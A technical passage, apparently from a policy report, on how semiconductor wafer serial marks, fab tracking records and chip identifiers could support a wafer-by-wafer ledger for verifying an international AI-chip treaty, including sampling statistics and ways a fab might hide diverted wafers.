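Marks on the front of the wafer are the hardest to keep readable. Iwase and Nadahara note that repeated polishing flattens soft marks there, and Koo and colleagues expect fab equipment to have trouble detecting them under many layers. *Semiconductor wafer with ID mark* reports that polishing easily erases marks on the front of the bevel, the sloping rim of the wafer, so it moves the supplier's mark to the back of the bevel. It adds that an erased mark is difficult to recut because nobody can read what it was. A fab could look up the number in its database, but the new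 mark would then be only as reliable as the database.

The T7 mark should survive much better because it is on the back, where polishing the front does not touch it, and is about 50 micrometres deep, ten to twenty times as deep as a typical soft mark. A film one micrometre thick would line the pits without filling them, and an etch that removed a few micrometres from the back would leave most of their depth. This reasoning is based on geometry, and measuring the actual survival rate would require fabs to read the same wafers at every stage. A film can also change how bright the dots look to a camera, so an intact mark may still be hard to read.

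Marx and colleagues, who argue in their patent for marking the front of the wafer instead, are less optimistic. They write that polishing the back completely destroys hard marks there. A light polish could not do this, because it would take only a few micrometres off a pit ten times as deep, but a fab that removed a thick layer from the back partway through production would destroy the marks. Some fabs probably do remove a good deal, since the 2026 application proposes marks 80 to 110 micrometres deep so that they stay readable after a chipmaker grinds the marked surface.

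### Back-grinding

The supplier mark normally disappears in back-grinding, when a manufacturer thins the finished wafer from behind before packaging the chips. The silicon removed kept the wafer stiff enough to handle, but it is no longer needed because the circuits occupy only a thin layer at the front. Li, in a thesis on thinning methods, explains that thinner silicon makes chips lighter and more compact and allows manufacturers to put several in one package. Manufacturers can thin the wafer by grinding or chemical-mechanical polishing, and both remove the marked surface.

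The final thickness depends on the product. As one indication, DISCO, a Japanese maker of grinding and cutting machines, offers a laser process for cutting up wafers less than 200 micrometres thick. Thinning a wafer from 775 micrometres to 200 removes 575 micrometres, about ten times the depth of the 58-micrometre mark and five times the depth of the deepest marks in the 2026 application.

The exact figure hardly matters to an inspector, because much lighter grinding is enough to remove the mark. On a wafer that starts 775 micrometres thick, a mark 58 micrometres deep is gone once the wafer is ground to 717 micrometres, and a mark 110 micrometres deep is gone at 665. An inspector who finds that a wafer is thinner than 665 micrometres does not need to look for the supplier's number.

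A memory chip in a stack has to be thin, but a large processor that sits alone under a metal lid may not need much thinning, and some manufacturers may skip it. The mark then lasts until they cut the wafer into dies, but it does not end up on a chip, because it lies outside the area of complete dies and is scrapped with the rest of the edge. The supplier mark disappears earlier than usual on wafers for chips with power wiring through the back, because the fab has to remove most of the silicon before the circuits are complete.

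A fab's own mark on the front of a wafer can survive back-grinding if polishing has not already worn it away. It could help an inspector follow a thinned wafer as far as the cutting machine. But it leads back to the fab's records, and treaty inspectors would want the supplier's number because the fab did not issue it.

### When an inspector could read the mark

The mark is easiest to check between the supplier's final polish and the wafer start. The back is still bare, polished silicon, the wafer is in a box or on a shelf, and the supplier's shipping list is available for comparison. An inspector could read the marks at the supplier's plant, when the shipment arrives, or in the fab's stockroom.

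The mark should stay on the wafer throughout production, which usually takes a few months for an advanced chip, though films may cover it. Checks during production are useful mainly when they are unannounced. If a wafer at a machine has a number that the fab has declared as scrapped or still in stock, the inspector has found a discrepancy. Wafers that really are scrap also keep their marks until someone crushes or polishes them for reuse.

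Inspectors have their last reliable chance to read the mark when the circuits are complete and the wafer is still at full thickness. For many chips, this is also when the wafer leaves the fab, because a separate packaging plant does the grinding. An inspector who reads the marks when wafers enter production and again when they leave the fab can compare the two lists. Any number that appears only on the first list must belong to a wafer that is still in production, scrapped, or missing. At the packaging plant, the inspector would have to read the marks before the wafers are ground. If a fab thins its own wafers, the second reading has to take place inside the fab, at the last step before thinning.

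## How fabs read marks and record each wafer

A fab reads a wafer's mark when the wafer arrives and again at selected points in production. Between readings, it tracks the wafer by its carrier, its slot in the carrier, and the machine where the carrier is. The fab records all of this in its factory database, called a manufacturing execution system (MES). An inspector tracing the history of a particular wafer would have to start with this database, so it matters how the records get there and who can change them.

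### Delivery and the first reading

A box of new wafers has a label, and the supplier can separately send a file of test results. SEMI specification T3 covers the box labels, and T6 covers the electronic test results. If the supplier lists the data by serial number, the file is more useful to an inspector than the label, and the fab knows which wafers to expect before anyone opens the box.

Some fabs check the wafers themselves on arrival. Fortrend, which makes wafer-handling machines, lists incoming inspection of vendors' wafers as a use of its mark readers. KLA's *Wafer Manufacturing* describes inspection machines for bare wafers, which suppliers can use before shipping and fabs can use on delivery. Each fab decides how many wafers to check, and one that trusts its supplier may read only a sample or put off the first reading until wafer start.

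Fabs usually read the marks with a wafer sorter, a machine that also moves wafers between carrier slots. A robot arm takes a wafer out of the carrier and sets it on a turntable, which rotates the wafer until a sensor finds the notch. The mark is at a fixed angle from the notch, so the sorter can locate it from there. A camera photographs the mark and software decodes it. *Automated reader speeds wafer fabrication*, in Vision Systems Design, describes a reader that does this for 300 mm wafers and can read text and dot codes on both sides.

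Reading the marks takes little time. Bailey and Clark (1999), who worked for a vendor of wafer-tracking software, describe a system that aligned, read and verified a carrier of 25 wafers in less than 90 seconds. HTT's *New WaferReaderDivision Brochure is out!* advertises a machine that reads 25 of the smaller 200 mm wafers within a minute. At 90 seconds per carrier, a fab that starts 50,000 wafers a month could read each one once in 50 hours of sorter time, so a treaty that required a complete reading at wafer start would add very little to the fab's work.

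According to the wafer reader's manual on ManualsOnline, a fab can reduce errors in reading text by specifying which characters can occur at each position. The software then rules out letters where only a digit is possible. It ignores this setting for T7 symbols, whose strong error correction makes it unnecessary.

### The record of a lot

Critical Manufacturing's *General Semiconductor Model*, a guide from a vendor of factory databases, recommends making the lot the main record, with each wafer as a separate entry within it. Each wafer has a position in a carrier, and the fab can also record how many chips it expects from the wafer.

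The fab gives the lot a number at wafer start. *Semiconductor Fabs III*, an engineer's account of data and automation in fabs, follows an imaginary lot 123, whose wafers are numbered 123-1 to 123-25. At each step, the system records the machine's name, the start and finish times, any measurements and any irregularities. The machines also record their own temperatures, pressures and voltages. The engineer estimates that 1,000 machines with 250 signals each, at half a megabyte per signal per hour, produce 125 gigabytes an hour, or about 1,000 terabytes a year. That assumes one reading a second, and newer machines can take 100 or more. The engineer does not work in an advanced fab, where the total may well be higher.

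The wafers in a lot can change during production. Engineers may send three wafers ahead to test a process before risking the other 22, or divide a lot into several smaller ones for an experiment and recombine them later. According to Bailey and Clark, characterising a process accurately can take 20 or more of these splits and merges. A wafer that began as number 7 in one lot can spend part of production in another. Its supplier mark stays the same, but the fab needs a complete history to know which wafer was "number 7" on a particular day.

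The order of the wafers within a carrier changes too. Some machines return wafers in reverse order, so the one from slot 1 ends up in slot 25, and others close up any empty slots. Wafers also get mixed up by mistake, especially at furnaces, which may process 200 at a time and then have to return each one to the right carrier. Bailey and Clark estimated that a fab could save two to four lots (50 to 100 wafers) a month by preventing mix-ups. They were selling software, which gave them a reason to choose a high figure, but their estimate is close to the 79 to 157 wafers that would yield 5,000 large AI chips on the assumptions used earlier. In a fab with that many honest mistakes, an inspector would have had trouble noticing a diversion of the same size.

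### Tracking by carrier and slot

Reading every mark at every step would be slow, and it is unnecessary if the fab tracks wafers by slot. Once a sorter has identified a wafer and its slot in a carrier, the fab can keep track of it without reading the mark again, as long as every machine returns its wafers to known slots. Critical Manufacturing's guide says that in 300 mm fabs, checking slots can be more reliable and cheaper than checking wafer marks at each step.

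A family of SEMI equipment standards defines the messages for this, and E87 covers carriers. *Introduction to the SEMI E87 Standard*, by PDF Solutions, which sells software for these standards, says E87 is universally required in 300 mm fabs. Under E87, the machine reads an arriving carrier's identification and sends it to the factory system, which checks it against the expected carrier. The machine then opens the carrier, scans the slots and sends a slot map, a list of the slots that contain wafers. If the map matches the database, processing can begin. In the setup that Critical Manufacturing's *Runtime Behavior* describes, an error in handling either the identification or the slot map puts the carrier on hold.

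The slot scan detects whether a wafer is present and seated properly, but it does not read the mark. The slot map stays the same if somebody swaps two wafers or replaces one with a wafer from elsewhere, so slot tracking can confirm how many wafers a carrier holds but not which ones.

E90 tracks a wafer from its original slot, through the machine, to the slot where it ends up, and records whether the wafer is waiting for processing, in process or finished. According to Critical Manufacturing's *Naming and Report Conventions*, each report can include the wafer's identifier, lot, location, source, destination and history. Critical Manufacturing's *Sub Material Tracking E90* explains that the factory database uses the start and finish messages to log the wafer in and out of the step.

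SEMI's *Standards New Activity Report Form (SNARF)*, a 2026 proposal to revise the E90 standard, describes E90 as "widely adopted" in 300 mm fabs and lists the final states that a machine can report for a wafer.

| Final state | What happened |
|---|---|
| Processed | The machine finished all its work on the wafer successfully |
| Rejected | The machine finished, but the result may have a problem |
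| Skipped | An operator or the factory system told the machine not to process the wafer |
| Stopped | Processing stopped partway, and the wafer needs special treatment |
| Aborted | The machine abandoned processing, and the wafer needs special treatment |
| Lost | The wafer broke, or somebody removed it from the machine |

An inspector would look hardest at wafers recorded as "lost", because the term covers both broken wafers and wafers that somebody has taken away. If a wafer broke, the fab should be able to produce the pieces, perhaps including the one with the mark.

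The proposal is meant to fill gaps in E90. Under the current standard, a machine with several processing chambers reports a wafer as "in process" from beginning to end, whichever chamber it is in. E90 also has no state for a wafer that engineers have finished by hand after a failure. The task force plans to vote on changes by January 2027. A separate SEMI proposal covers machines that gather wafers into batches. E90 does not call for further reports on a batch's location while the machine is assembling it.

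A more basic limitation is that a machine without a mark reader can only repeat the identifier that the factory system assigned to the wafer's slot. SEMI explains in its summary of E90 that the factory system manages information about wafers and the machine provides the services for doing so. The machine's report is good evidence that it processed a wafer from slot 7, but no evidence of which wafer it was. Some machines do have readers, and Vision Systems Design's *Vision system tracks wafer processes* describes one inside an ion implanter, a machine that shoots charged atoms into the silicon. The reader reads each wafer's number just before processing, so the machine can confirm that it has, for example, wafer 12 of lot 500.

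### AMD's Dresden fab

*OCR strategy for successful 100% single-wafer tracking* (Semiconductor Digest, 2003), by the AMD engineer Olaf Zimmerhackl, describes how much work it took to keep such records accurate. OCR, or optical character recognition, is the reading of text by camera. AMD's processor fab in Dresden used sorters for 200 mm wafers with text marks, so the article doesn't describe a modern 300 mm fab. But few fabs have published so much about their problems reading marks.

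AMD had more than 50 sorters and used them partly to shuffle the wafers in each lot, which helps engineers find faults. If the wafers always stayed in the same order, every machine that damaged the first wafer in a lot would damage the same wafer, and engineers could not tell which machine was responsible. But each shuffle makes the old slot records outdated, so AMD had to update the slot positions in its database more than 60 times during production.

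At every sort, the system compared the carrier's identity, the slot map and the number on every wafer with the database. If anything did not match, the whole lot went on hold until a technician found out why.

The biggest problem was films covering the marks. The films' effect changed often as engineers adjusted processes or introduced new products. Zimmerhackl's group tried to have the films cleared from the marks, but the people running production were reluctant to change a working process. Software filters did not always help, but better focus, lighting and alignment made a large difference.

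The marks were also in different places. A sorter looked first opposite the notch, then at the notch, and then 22 degrees away, where reclaimed wafers were marked. Reprocessed test wafers had a crossed-out old mark and a new mark somewhere else. An honest fab would therefore have wafers in its stockroom that looked tampered with, so treaty inspectors could not treat every crossed-out number as a violation. They would need records that linked the old number to the new one.

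Sorters wasted a lot of time when they first looked for a mark in the wrong place. AMD therefore stored the position of each wafer's mark in its database and sent that position to the sorter before the reading. If the sorter could not read the mark there, it tried other camera settings and then other positions. If those also failed, it photographed every possible position and recorded the mark as unread.

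AMD found that many lots were on hold because one wafer in the lot was unreadable. It then let the system infer that wafer's identity if the system had read all the others correctly and the slot map matched the database. If two or more wafers were unread, the lot still went on hold, because the slot records were probably wrong.

Suppose, for illustration, that a sorter can read 99% of wafers and its failures are independent. It will fail to read at least one of the 25 wafers in 22% of lots, and those lots go on hold. If the system accepts one unread wafer per lot, the share on hold falls to less than 3%. AMD reports that this rule reduced read failures and calls to technicians by more than half.

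In an honest fab, if 24 wafers are in the right slots and the remaining slot holds a wafer with an illegible mark, that wafer is almost certainly the missing one. A cheating fab could exploit this inference by replacing a good wafer with a defective one that has a damaged mark. The system would then record the defective wafer under the good wafer's number. Replacing one wafer per lot would remove 4% of production, or 2,000 wafers a month in a fab that starts 50,000 a month. Inspectors would need the database to show whether a camera read each number or software inferred it.

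### Read rates since then

Fabs seldom publish their read rates, so there is no good figure for a modern 300 mm fab. In 2003 AMD described its rate as acceptable and expected it to improve, because newer wafers had the mark closer to the edge, where the fab could control the films better. Zhang and colleagues achieved a 100% rate with small dot codes on polished wafers, which is closer to a best case than to an average.

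The causes of failed reads have not changed much. *ID Reading and Traceability in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, by the industrial camera maker Basler, lists low contrast, glare from the polished surface, and distortion when the mark is on the curved edge. Photonics Online's *Vision Systems Guide Wafers Through Manufacturing Process* adds that soft marks are harder to read than deep ones. It also found that some fabs move wafers between carriers only with sorters, which gives them many chances to read the marks, while others let the processing machines do this.

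A verifier would have to measure what share of wafer marks each declared fab reads successfully, for instance by reading the same few lots at several stages of production. Inspectors could then decide how many missing readings to accept as normal. If a fab usually fails to read one wafer in a thousand but fails to read one in fifty in a particular month, inspectors would have reason to investigate.

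The equipment for such a test would probably differ from fab to fab. SEMI (2002) approved E118, a common communication standard for wafer readers, but now lists it as inactive.

### The supplier's number or the fab's own

Fabs differ in which number they use to identify a wafer. Bailey and Clark reported in 1999 that many fabs cut a second, shorter number into each wafer because operators could not reliably use suppliers' numbers of 12 to 18 characters. The extra mark required laser and cleaning steps, and the space it took up could have reduced the number of chips by as much as 1.5%. Bailey and Clark argued that the supplier's number was enough if fabs used automatic readers.

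Second numbers are still in use. Microtronic (2024) advertises an inspection and sorting machine that can read either "In-House or Vendor Scribe" on the top or bottom of the wafer, so its customers evidently include users of both.

*Methods for selectively forming identification mark on semiconductor wafer* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2021) is a patent belonging to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. In one version of the system it describes, the back of the wafer has a dot code and a second mark. On the front, the fab cuts its own string of six characters, a dash and four more characters, which differs from the second mark. If later layers make the front mark illegible, the fab cuts it again in a higher layer. Back-grinding removes both marks on the back, and outside packaging and testing companies then track the wafer by a mark on the front. In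 a version for 300 mm wafers, the front has no mark until the circuits are complete.

Any fab that used the patented system would depend on its own records after grinding, though the patent does not prove that TSMC's fabs work this way.

Other fabs seem to use the supplier's number as the wafer's main identifier. A tutorial from Critical Manufacturing includes a sample wafer record with the lot number HQ33LG7.11, which looks like a fab's own number, and the wafer identifier HC9ES056SEB2_ML. The identifier's first twelve characters have the form of a supplier mark, ending in B2, the correct check characters for the preceding ten. The sample is probably based on a real wafer in a database that kept the supplier's number alongside the fab's lot number.

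A fab that uses its own numbers has good reasons to keep a link to the supplier's. If a crystal is defective, the fab needs to find every wafer that came from it, and the supplier will ask for the serial numbers. But SEMI's summaries of E87 and E90 do not mention any duty to keep this link. A fab that skipped the first reading might know only that a certain box of wafers went into a certain lot. That could be enough for a quality complaint, but not for an inspector to trace an individual wafer.

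Keeping both numbers is easy. The physics laboratory CERN does so for the silicon wafers in its particle detectors. Its production database generates a serial number for each wafer, and *Additional information*, a page of instructions for the database, requires users to enter the manufacturer's number as well. The database rejects any attempt to register a second wafer with the same manufacturer's number. A treaty could require declared fabs to follow the same two rules.

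### From wafer to chip

Toward the end of production, the fab switches from counting wafers to counting chips. Critical Manufacturing's guide places this switch between wafer test, when a machine touches fine needles to each die's contacts and measures how it works, and die attach, when another machine mounts the good dies in their packages. Under the guide's approach, the fab tracks dies on wafer maps instead of giving each one its own database entry.

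A wafer map is a grid with a position for every die. SEMI's E142 standard defines its format, and PDF Solutions' *SEMI E142* lists the contents as the die layout, test result codes, identifiers for individual devices, and transfer records. When a packaging machine moves a die from a wafer to a strip or tray, a transfer record can link the old position to the new one. With a complete set of these records, a fab can trace a packaged chip back to its place on the wafer.

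*Major Revision Underway for SEMI E142* (Sun, 2026) explains that wafer-test machines use their own coordinates, which often do not match those of E142. A die in column 3 on one map could be in column 12 on another. SEMI has proposed a standard way to convert between them and planned a vote on it for August and September 2026. The mismatch matters when an inspector checks whether two chips have the same recorded position, but not when the inspector only wants to know which wafer a chip came from.

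Many chips also have an electronic number, called the chip identifier or ECID. According to Cankaya's *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, it typically gives the chip's lot, wafer number and position on the wafer. The fab writes the number at wafer test, in fuses inside the chip. An electric current blows a fuse, permanently changing it from, for example, a zero to a one. Somebody can corrupt the number later by blowing more fuses, but cannot restore a blown fuse without rebuilding part of the circuit.

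The number needs few fuses. A lot code of six letters or digits takes 32 bits, a wafer number up to 25 takes five, and a position on a grid of up to 16 columns and 16 rows takes eight, for a total of 45 bits. Real chips may use a different format or store other information as well.

Electronic identification of chips dates back to at least 2005. *Method for performing statistical post processing in semiconductor manufacturing using ID cells* (Allen, Castaneda and Looi, 2005), a patent from the chip company LSI Logic, describes using identification cells in chips to analyse wafer test results. An inspector can read a modern identifier through four or five test pins on the circuit board, without opening the package. Processors made of chiplets, smaller dies combined in one package, may have many identifiers. According to Siemens' *Why traceability matters* (2026), complex devices can contain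 dozens of chiplets, each of which needs its own record. One processor can therefore be traced to several wafers.

The chip's identifier does not normally contain the supplier's number. Suppose an inspector reads a chip and finds lot N4K217, wafer 12, column 7, row 3. To find out which blank wafer the chip came from, the inspector has to look in the fab's database, where an entry might link wafer 12 of that lot to the supplier number 12345678AS. By this time grinding or cutting has destroyed the mark. If the fab changed that one entry, the chip would appear to come from a different blank wafer, and nothing in the chip would reveal the change. A fab could also store the supplier's ten characters in the chip, using about 52 more bits, but the fab's test machine would still write them.

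Chip identifiers remain useful for checking a fab's declared output. If inspectors read the chips in a data centre and find some from a wafer that the fab never declared, or 65 from a wafer with room for 64, the declaration is wrong. This check requires a full list of the identifiers the fab has issued. Cankaya believes TSMC almost certainly has one, but infers this from normal industry practice.

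### Who writes the records

The fab controls nearly all these records, and it can override many of the checks that produce them. When a machine cannot read a carrier's identity or finds an unexpected slot map, E87 requires it to wait for the factory system. If the factory system tells it to proceed, the machine changes the status to "verification OK". Critical Manufacturing's list of messages also includes a setting that lets a machine accept a carrier without reading its identity when the reader is missing or out of service. SEMI's *China I&C TC Summer Meeting Minutes* (2023) refer to a similar setting for skipping the slot scan. These settings have legitimate uses, since a broken sensor could otherwise stop a very expensive machine. But an inspector who sees "verification OK" in a log cannot assume that a sensor checked the carrier.

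The detail in these records does make careless cheating risky. To hide a wafer after processing it, a fab would have to change the lot record, the slot history, the reports from every machine that handled the wafer, the measurements and the test map, and all the changes would have to agree. These data may be in separate systems. In 2003, for example, AMD's sorters kept pictures of unread marks on their own computers, while messages about the same wafers went through the factory system, and AMD matched the two by time. An inspector could ask for pictures of every mark, including those the sorter had read, and compare a sample with the database.

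A state that planned ahead could enter false wafer numbers at the start, and machines without mark readers would repeat them in thousands of authentic reports. Cankaya proposes tamper-evident records to guard against insiders who later alter a chipmaker's records, but such records would not reveal an entry that was false from the beginning. Inspectors would have to compare the wafers themselves with the supplier's shipping list to catch the false entry.

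## A wafer-by-wafer ledger for a treaty

Inspectors would need suppliers' shipping lists before they could compare them with a fab's wafers. The natural choice to collect the lists is the verifier, the international body or other state that checks compliance with the treaty. Its wafer ledger would record every serial number that suppliers issue and what happens to each wafer until a manufacturer cuts it into chips or scraps it. Several treaty proposals would monitor the materials that fabs buy but would not track individual wafers.

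### What treaty proposals would monitor

Baker proposes that inspectors look for undeclared purchases of materials to detect whether a state is under-reporting a fab's output, hiding machines or running a secret fab. At declared fabs, which a state has reported to the verifier and opened to inspection, they would monitor the fab's purchases. They can't do that at a fab they don't know about, so to detect secret fabs they would monitor suppliers' sales.

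Barnett and colleagues rate the readiness of restrictions on silicon wafers and other inputs as medium, which on their scale means that implementing them would take significant effort. A restriction determines who may buy wafers, but an inspector can't learn from it what a permitted buyer does with them.

Scher and Thiergart come closer to accounting. They suggest that intelligence agencies and an international body track the major parts of the chip supply chain, starting with raw materials, and they estimate that this would take one to three years to develop. They also suggest chain-of-custody documents for components and inventory audits in fabs. But they doubt that raw materials are specific enough to AI to be worth tracking, and blank wafers have the same problem. A ledger partly avoids it, because the ledger only has to show that each wafer went into a declared fab, where inspectors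 can find out what the fab prints on it. Most of the entries would still have nothing to do with AI.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* requires monitoring of "key inputs" to chip production but does not name wafers among them. Its commentary recommends starting with high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory packaged beside an AI processor), processor die fabrication, later steps such as packaging, and the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. These are sensible places to start because very few companies are involved in each.

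In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) propose using customs records to follow raw materials across borders. Inspectors would also use a fab's floor area or number of lithography machines to estimate its maximum output, but this upper limit would be far too rough to reveal a few missing lots.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) includes a table that sorts the measures in eight treaty proposals into categories. Six of the eight would track chip production and three would inspect fabs, but the table has no category for wafers or other materials. A short search found no proposals that use wafer serial numbers. The ledger below is therefore hypothetical, based on nuclear accounting and the draft treaty's rules for finished chips.

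### Who would report what

A wafer's entry in the ledger would begin when the supplier cuts the serial number. Whoever holds the wafer would then report each change.

| Event | Who reports it | What the report contains |
|---|---|---|
| Issue | Supplier | The serial number, the plant and the date |
| Shipment | Supplier | The numbers in each box and the destination |
| Receipt | Fab | The numbers on the wafers that arrived |
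| Wafer start | Fab | The number, with the fab's own lot and wafer number |
| Completion | Fab | The numbers on finished wafers before thinning |
| Scrap | Supplier or fab | The number, the reason and the location of the pieces |
| Reclaim | Reclaim company | The old number and any new one |
| Stock | Everyone who holds wafers | A full list of numbers on a fixed day |

Every wafer would have one holder at a time, so the verifier would know whom to ask if a wafer went missing. If a supplier shipped a box to a fab, the supplier would stay responsible for the wafers until the fab confirmed that they had arrived.

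The draft treaty contains similar rules for AI chips. Each state would register its larger groups of chips, with serial numbers where available, and update the register at least every 90 days. It would also give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working ones until the treaty's technical body had certified their destruction. This last rule would suit wafers well, because a fab would have to keep a broken wafer on its books until an inspector had seen the pieces, and so could not hide a wafer's removal by claiming it had broken.

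The notice period would work less well for wafers. A fab that starts 50,000 wafers a month starts about 1,700 a day and could not wait two weeks for permission to use each one. A file of serial numbers at the end of each day would be more practical.

Inspectors would still need time to find the wafers. Otherwise, whenever they asked to see a particular one, the fab could reply that it had just gone into production. Baker discusses the same problem with chips and suggests a minimum period between receiving them and shipping them on. A fab could likewise file a list of the wafers it intended to start, then leave them in the stockroom for two days. At 50,000 wafers a month, this would require about 3,300 extra wafers in stock, a real but modest expense for a company that runs an advanced fab.

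The ledger would need little storage. If every fab in the world took part and together they started 10 million wafers a month, with eight 100-byte reports per wafer, the ledger would grow by 8 gigabytes a month, which would fit on a memory stick. The industry also already has some of the standards the ledger would need. Huntley explains in *Traceability and Security across the Supply Chain* that SEMI has developed standards for tracing products both within a factory and between companies in the supply chain. The ledger would depend mainly on tracing between companies, because comparing the supplier's report with the fab's makes the ledger hard to falsify.

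### The balance

At the end of each period, the verifier would check the account of the fab's stockroom:

unexplained wafers = opening stock + receipts − starts − scrap − returns − closing stock

Suppose a fab begins the month with 12,000 blank wafers and receives 50,000 more. It starts processing 49,000, scraps 200 blanks and returns 300 to the supplier, so it should have 12,500 left. If inspectors find 12,480, 20 wafers are unaccounted for.

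In this sum, scrap includes only wafers that the fab discarded before starting them. Wafers that break during production belong in a separate account. That account begins with the wafers already in production, adds the starts, and subtracts the wafers that are finished, scrapped or still in process. If the fab put all its scrap in the stockroom account, it would twice subtract any wafer that broke during production, once as a start and once as scrap.

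Nuclear inspectors do much the same calculation, and the IAEA calls the difference "material unaccounted for". A plant that handles powders or liquids normally has some, because no instrument measures them exactly. For countable items such as wafers, the difference should be zero, so any unexplained wafer is either a mistake or a violation.

With totals alone, the inspector knows that 20 wafers are missing but has no way to look for them. A list of serial numbers identifies the 20 wafers, their supplier, the boxes they came in, the day they arrived and their last holder. The inspector can also use the list to recognize a missing wafer that turns up a year later, whether in a scrap bin, which would resolve that part of the case, or at another fab, which would be a much more important finding.

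As with the banknotes, a list also prevents errors from cancelling out, for instance when the supplier accidentally packs 20 extra wafers in the same month that 20 others disappear.

### An example with 100 missing wafers

The following figures are invented for illustration. A supplier issues 100,000 serial numbers in three months. The verifier then compares the supplier's reports with those of the fab that bought most of the wafers.

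| Last report in the ledger | Wafers accounted for | Wafers unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected by the supplier | 2,990 | 10 |
| In the supplier's warehouse | 7,000 | 0 |
| Shipped, but not received | 0 | 75 |
| Received by the fab | 89,910 | 15 |
| Total | 99,900 | 100 |

The fab's part of the account covers 89,910 wafers, of which it started 84,000, held 5,000 in stock, scrapped 410 before starting them and returned 500.

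The serial numbers let the verifier split the loss into three smaller problems, where otherwise it would know only that a tenth of one percent of the wafers had disappeared. The 75 wafers missing between the supplier and the fab were three complete boxes of 25, so the inspector should start with the delivery company. The supplier rejected ten wafers but cannot produce the pieces, which may mean that somebody threw them away too early. The 15 missing from the fab arrived in 15 different boxes over three months, which looks more like carelessness than theft, although a careful thief might also take one wafer at a time.

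At the 64 dies per wafer worked out earlier for a chip of 800 square millimetres, 100 wafers could yield 6,400 chips before losses, or 3,200 if half the dies are faulty. For a chip of 400 square millimetres, the same formula gives 143 dies per wafer, or 14,300 chips before losses. Because the number of chips depends heavily on the design, it would be simpler for a treaty to set its tolerance in wafers.

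That tolerance would depend on what the treaty was meant to prevent. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. A ledger that reliably detected the loss of 50 or 100 wafers would be useful against projects of that size. The draft treaty is much stricter and forbids groups of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. The H100 is an Nvidia AI processor with a die of a little over 800 square millimetres, so one wafer could supply about four groups of 16, or two if half the dies failed. A ledger with millions of entries is unlikely to be accurate to a single wafer, so a treaty with such a low limit would have to rely on other checks, such as control of the memory and packaging that each processor needs.

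### How many wafers to check

Inspectors would not have to check every entry themselves. If a fraction f of the entries is false and an inspector checks n of them at random, the probability of finding at least one false entry is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the entries are false, a single check has a 99% chance of finding a true one. The chance that 299 checks all find true entries is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%, so an inspector has a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry. 299 checks are about as effective for a million wafers as for ten thousand.

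The inspector must check more wafers when false entries are rarer. If only 0.1% are false, as in the example of 100 wafers in 100,000, the inspector must check 2,995. A sorter that takes 90 seconds to read a carrier of 25, the speed of the older equipment described earlier, could read 299 wafers in 18 minutes and 2,995 in three hours.

Those times assume that the sorter reads full carriers, which would be a mistake if the false entries were bunched together. A fab that wanted to divert wafers might well take whole carriers. Suppose that every entry is false for 1% of the carriers and correct for the rest. Reading all 25 wafers in each of 12 carriers gives only an 11% chance of finding a false entry, because the inspector has made 12 independent checks instead of 299. Reading one wafer in each of 299 carriers restores the 95% chance, but the sorter has to load about 25 times as many carriers.

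Repeated visits make small diversions easier to detect. If a fab falsified 79 of 50,000 entries, enough for the 5,000 chips discussed earlier if every die worked, one round of 299 checks would have about a 38% chance of finding at least one false entry. Over six monthly rounds, with the same number of false entries each time, the chance would rise to 94%. Baker recommends inspections at short notice and random times, which would make it harder for a fab to correct its stock just before each visit.

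Inspectors would have to sample for both missing and undeclared wafers, a distinction Baker makes for chips in data centres. To find missing wafers, they would pick numbers from the ledger and ask the fab to produce the matching wafers. To find undeclared ones, they would pick wafers from the shelves and machines and look up their numbers in the ledger. Each check would miss the violation that the other is meant to detect. Both assume that the marks are genuine, since a wafer with a copied number would match its entry.

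If an inspector sealed a shipping box after reading the marks on the wafers inside, a later inspector could check one seal instead of 25 marks and would not have to expose the wafers to dust. Wasil and colleagues cite the IAEA's seals, each with a unique identifier, as a precedent for inspecting computer hardware, and the draft treaty quotes an IAEA figure of more than 23,000 seals installed at nuclear facilities.

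The number of visits also seems manageable. Monthly inspections at 50 fabs and 50 wafer plants would come to 1,200 a year. According to Baker, the IAEA carried out 2,900 field inspections a year in 2019 and 2020. Those inspections involve very different work, so the comparison applies only to the number of visits.

### Suppliers outside the treaty

The ledger lists only the wafers that suppliers report. If a supplier is in a country that has not joined the treaty, its wafers have no entries, and the verifier cannot tell how many the supplier has sold or to whom.

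A rule that declared fabs may use only wafers whose numbers are in the ledger would deal with most of this problem at those fabs, because any other wafer an inspector found there would be a violation. The rule would also give suppliers a commercial reason to take part, since those that refused would lose the declared fabs as customers. They could still sell to a hidden fab, though customs records might reveal those sales if the wafers crossed a member country's border.

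A harder case is a supplier and a fab under the same government. Comparing their books is useful because two separate organisations keep them. If a government could give orders to both, the supplier could make an extra thousand wafers and secretly deliver them to the fab, and both could leave them out of their books. The books would still match, with no gaps. This is plausible in China, which has several wafer suppliers as well as fabs.

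Inspectors would then have to check the supplier's output against its use of silicon, which is much less precise. A finished 300 mm wafer weighs about 128 grams, so a plant that makes ten million a year produces roughly 1,280 tonnes of wafers, and it loses a good deal more silicon in sawing and grinding. A 0.1% error in weighing the finished wafers would equal 10,000 wafers, so weighing would not reveal an extra thousand.

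It would be better to count the wafers as they come off the saw or go through the laser marker, since sawing is what turns an ingot into separate wafers. Baker suggests installing monitoring instruments on chip-making machines, and the verifier could do the same with marking machines. A camera that recorded every number as the laser cut it would give the verifier its own list of issued numbers. The supplier could still cut wafers on an undeclared machine, so inspectors would need access to the whole plant.

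Nuclear accounting has a similar gap. Under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards agreements, inspectors do not keep accounts at uranium mines and mills. Baker points out that the IAEA therefore cannot assume its books include all mined uranium. The later Additional Protocols allow some checks at these sites but still do not require detailed accounts. A wafer ledger that started only when wafers arrived at the fab would have the same weakness.

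### Stockpiles from before the treaty

Fabs and dealers would already have blank wafers when the treaty came into force. The draft treaty gives states 120 days to register their larger groups of AI chips, and a similar deadline could apply to wafers. But a government that expected a treaty could put wafers aside during the negotiations, when buying them would still be legal.

A large stockpile would take up little room. Ten thousand wafers fit into 400 shipping boxes and could yield 640,000 of the large chips in the example, or 320,000 if half the dies failed. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, so even the lower figure could add about 1.6% to the total.

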